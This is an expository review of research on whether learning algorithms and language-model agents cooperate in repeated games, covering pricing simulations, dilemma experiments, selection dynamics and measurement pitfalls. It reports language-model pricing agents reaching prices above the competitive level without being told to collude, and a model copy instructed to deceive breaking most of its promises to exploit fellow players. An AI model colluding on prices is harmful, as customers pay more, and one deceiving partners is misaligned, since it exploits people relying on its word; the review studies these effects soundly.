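Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces research on whether algorithms might learn to do this to around 2015. Interest grew in 2020, when Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learners in a simulated market often learn to charge more than the competitive price without being programmed to collude. If one cut its price, prices fell and then gradually rose again, much as in the temporary price wars that Green and Porter described.

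Later simulations produced similar results with other kinds of learning and with imperfect monitoring, according to the review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). But whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether the algorithm also learns from what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge.

Evidence also comes from real markets. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this if high prices depend on how each seller responds to the other. Another study found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will respond at once, so high prices alone do not prove that both sellers have learned to punish price cuts.

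Most of this research covers markets with two sellers, where collusion is easiest. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of 1 equally, and any of them can take all of it for one round by slightly undercutting the others. After that round, competition drives everyone's profit to zero. The seller that undercuts gains 1 − 1/n once and then loses 1/n in every later round, so collusion requires a δ of at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

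Sara Fish and colleagues extended this research to pricing agents built on language models, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes. They found that such agents could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This gives regulators a reason not to treat successful cooperation between AI agents as good in itself.

### Language models in four dilemmas

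Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far of ways to help language models cooperate. They tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025, so in December 2026 they were roughly one to two and a half years behind the strongest public models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

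The models played four games, including the standard prisoner's dilemma. In the *public goods game*, each of three players can keep 1 unit or put it in a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the *traveller's dilemma*, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. The same reasoning applies at 4 and at 3, so it ends with both naming 2.

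The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and omitted the games' familiar names. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In single-round games, nearly all the models defected almost every time, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The only exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of *mechanism*, meaning changes to the rules that leave the players' goals alone:

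- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners in each round and see their partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
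- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions. If each player who defects has to pay the other 2, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed and voted on the terms. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoffs after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

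| Mechanism | Average payoff | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues extended Friedman's version of the folk theorem to nearly all of these mechanisms. Under each mechanism the theorem covers, players can reach full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, although repetition and reputation with fuller records require a high enough δ. When players see only their partners' records, or have a limited memory like the one in the experiments, Tewolde and colleagues proved only the weaker result for Nash equilibrium. A player who sees that a partner recently defected, but not against whom, cannot tell whether the defection was a betrayal or a justified punishment.

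The theorem does not explain why contracts did more than three times as well as reputation with fuller records, because in theory both can support full cooperation and both also have an equilibrium in which everyone defects.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the difference may lie in how easy the mechanisms are to understand. A contract states the new incentives openly, and with a mediator, a player only has to decide whether to delegate. Reputation requires a model to interpret other players' histories and predict how future partners will interpret its own. In the reputation games, the models often mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde also warns that the results apply to particular versions of each mechanism. The reputation games, for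 instance, gave players no way to agree on what counts as a good record.

Mediators and contracts also have an advantage over repetition because something outside the game enforces them. The experiment suggests that agents should use binding payments when they have a reliable way to make them, but it doesn't show how well contracts would work if agents could break them.

### Was the future long enough?

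The average of 0.59 for repetition hides large differences between the four games. The condition for grim trigger, δ ≥ g/(g + l), gives the patience each game requires:

| Game | δ needed for full cooperation | Average payoff with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.50 | 0.33 |

At δ = 0.8, players could sustain full cooperation in all four games, but the models did best in the game that requires the most patience and poorly in the one that requires the least. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or appears often in their training data.

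They also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff, out of a possible 2, was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. They concluded that cooperation under repetition is insensitive to δ. But cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/2 and risk-dominant at 2/3, and all three values of δ are above both thresholds, so a player who follows the theory closely could cooperate at all three.

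Raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the trust that grim trigger requires, from 43 to 11 per cent, but this would not change the models' choice if they already expected their partners to cooperate more than 43 per cent of the time. The same models defected in a single round, which is equivalent to δ = 0, so they respond to the prospect of future rounds. Tests at values such as 0.3 and 0.6 would be needed to tell whether they switch near the thresholds or start cooperating as soon as a prompt mentions another round.

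Kasberger and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, with different values of δ and the reward. It cooperated about 75 to 80 per cent of the time throughout, including in a case where cooperation is not an equilibrium. Newer models defect much more in single rounds, so we can't assume that they are also insensitive to δ.

### When successful models spread

The simulated selection starts with equal shares of the six models and gradually increases the share of those that score above average. Users might have a similar effect by switching to agents that get better results. Selection removed the remaining cooperation when there was no mechanism, but it raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.99 when the game was repeated.

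When a population uses two strategies, the share using each at the start can determine which one spreads. In the standard dilemma at δ = 0.8, grim trigger averages 2 against itself and 0.8 against constant defection. Constant defection averages 1.4 against grim trigger and 1 against itself. If half the population uses grim trigger, its users average 1.4 and the defectors 1.2, so grim trigger spreads. If only a fifth use it, they average 1.04 and the defectors 1.08, so defection spreads. The threshold is 25 per cent, which is also the probability a single player must assign to the other using grim trigger for it to do as well as defection at this δ.

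The six models evidently started on the cooperative side of such a line. Selection among them doesn't show that cooperation would spread from a low starting level, or that it would survive if a new model joined that was built to exploit the others.

Selection can also favour free-riders if agents compete mainly with members of their own group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) simulated selection among another set of models in two populations. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it always earned more than the others. When the population was 30 and groups formed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the groups faced a serious enough danger.

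### Do models adapt to their partners?

Huynh and colleagues used newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They chose models that companies might use to run many agents at once, so even the recent ones are not their makers' most capable.

Each of six players starts with 40 units. The game has ten rounds, and in each one a player can add nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool is below the target of 120 units at the end, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. A fair share of the target is 20 units per player. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is at least 0.5.

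Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid more at each level of risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

To test whether the models responded to others, Huynh and colleagues placed each one with five scripted partners, for a total of 1,000 games. The partners always gave nothing, always gave a fair share, always gave the maximum or copied the group. In 700 of these games, the best reply was to contribute nothing, and no model ever did. The models played perfectly in only 186 games, and in all of those the best reply happened to be a fair share.

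For four of the models, however, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, and most of them gave less to very generous groups. If a model has no information that its partners follow a script, contributing at first might also be a reasonable way to test how they respond. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the outcome was settled, when no belief about the others could justify it.

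The prompt in these games did not give the players a goal. When a different prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut its own from 19.9 to 1.4. The games with scripted partners did not include this instruction, so they may understate how well the models can adapt given a clear goal. Even with the instruction, both models contributed a full share when the risk was only 10 per cent.

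A fixed habit can also cause a group to fail. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose everyone has contributed 2 per round and p is 0.9. Each player has 22 units left, and the pool needs 2 more from each. If the others pay, a player who also pays keeps 20 for certain, while one who doesn't keeps an expected 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. Stopping in the last round therefore leaves a player worse off here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini models and one Qwen model reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

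Messages can help models recover from mistakes. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which 10 per cent of moves were randomly reversed. When the players could message each other, the chance that a player returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent.

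The same messages helped dishonest players in some games. A copy told to deceive broke 84 per cent of its promises to cooperate. In the two-player dilemma, its partner could stop cooperating in response. But in a four-player public goods game, the other players couldn't keep it from benefiting from their contributions. When one deceiver joined three well-meaning players, messages raised its payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while the others' payoffs fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

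### What a cooperation rate measures

Most of these studies report how often players cooperate, but very different behaviour can produce the same rate. A rate of 50 per cent in the standard dilemma could mean that both players alternate between cooperation and defection, that half of the pairs always cooperate while the rest always defect, or that everyone chooses at random. The average payoff is 1.5 in all three cases, so payoffs don't distinguish them either. To find out whether a threat supports the cooperation, researchers have to make one player deviate and watch what the other does.

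The measured cooperation rate also depends on which rounds a study counts. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that repetition did not reliably make GPT-4o more cooperative and often made it less so. But that study measured choices in the final round, where the incentive to cooperate is weakest.

Technical errors can also distort the figures. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their earlier study of seven models. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. They had also compared the results with the prediction for a game with a known last round, although they never told the models when the game would end. In the valid answers, models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with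 promises. Because the models did not know which round was last, this is compatible with equilibrium.

Limited memory makes the rate even harder to interpret. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. It compared three versions of each model: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on examples of good answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

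Language models cooperated less when they saw more of the past, an effect that Liu and colleagues call the *memory curse*. On average over six games, the cooperation rate fell by about 1 percentage point for text-prediction models, 8 points for models trained on examples and 11 points for models with further training. Tewolde and colleagues found no clear effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they compared only two, three and four rounds of memory.

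The folk theorem usually assumes that players remember everything, so it may seem odd that more memory reduces cooperation. One possible reason is that a longer record contains more defections to react to. Suppose two players usually cooperate, but each defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time. A record of 2 rounds contains at least one defection about 4 per cent of the time, and a record of 40 rounds about 55 per cent of the time. An unforgiving player who sees 40 rounds would therefore defect far more often than one who sees 2, even if both had the same strategy and their partners behaved the same way. Players with short memories might cooperate more only because they soon forget defections.

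A higher cooperation rate does not necessarily mean better strategic play either. In one of the games, each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit both of the others. The text-prediction models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, which is close to what random choices would produce, and this rate barely changed as the benefit fell. The models with the most training cooperated only 9 to 12 per cent of the time, but somewhat more often when the benefit was larger. The prompts gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, and grim trigger requires a δ of only 0.42 at the largest benefit and 0.91 at the smallest. Patient players could therefore have sustained full cooperation at every benefit level, but none of the three groups came close on average.

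Liu and colleagues also gave different versions of the models identical records of past play and changed only the instructions about the future. The models' choices depended on whether they were told that the round was final or that play might continue. This kind of test separates the effect of expected future play from the effect of past play, which an overall cooperation rate cannot do.
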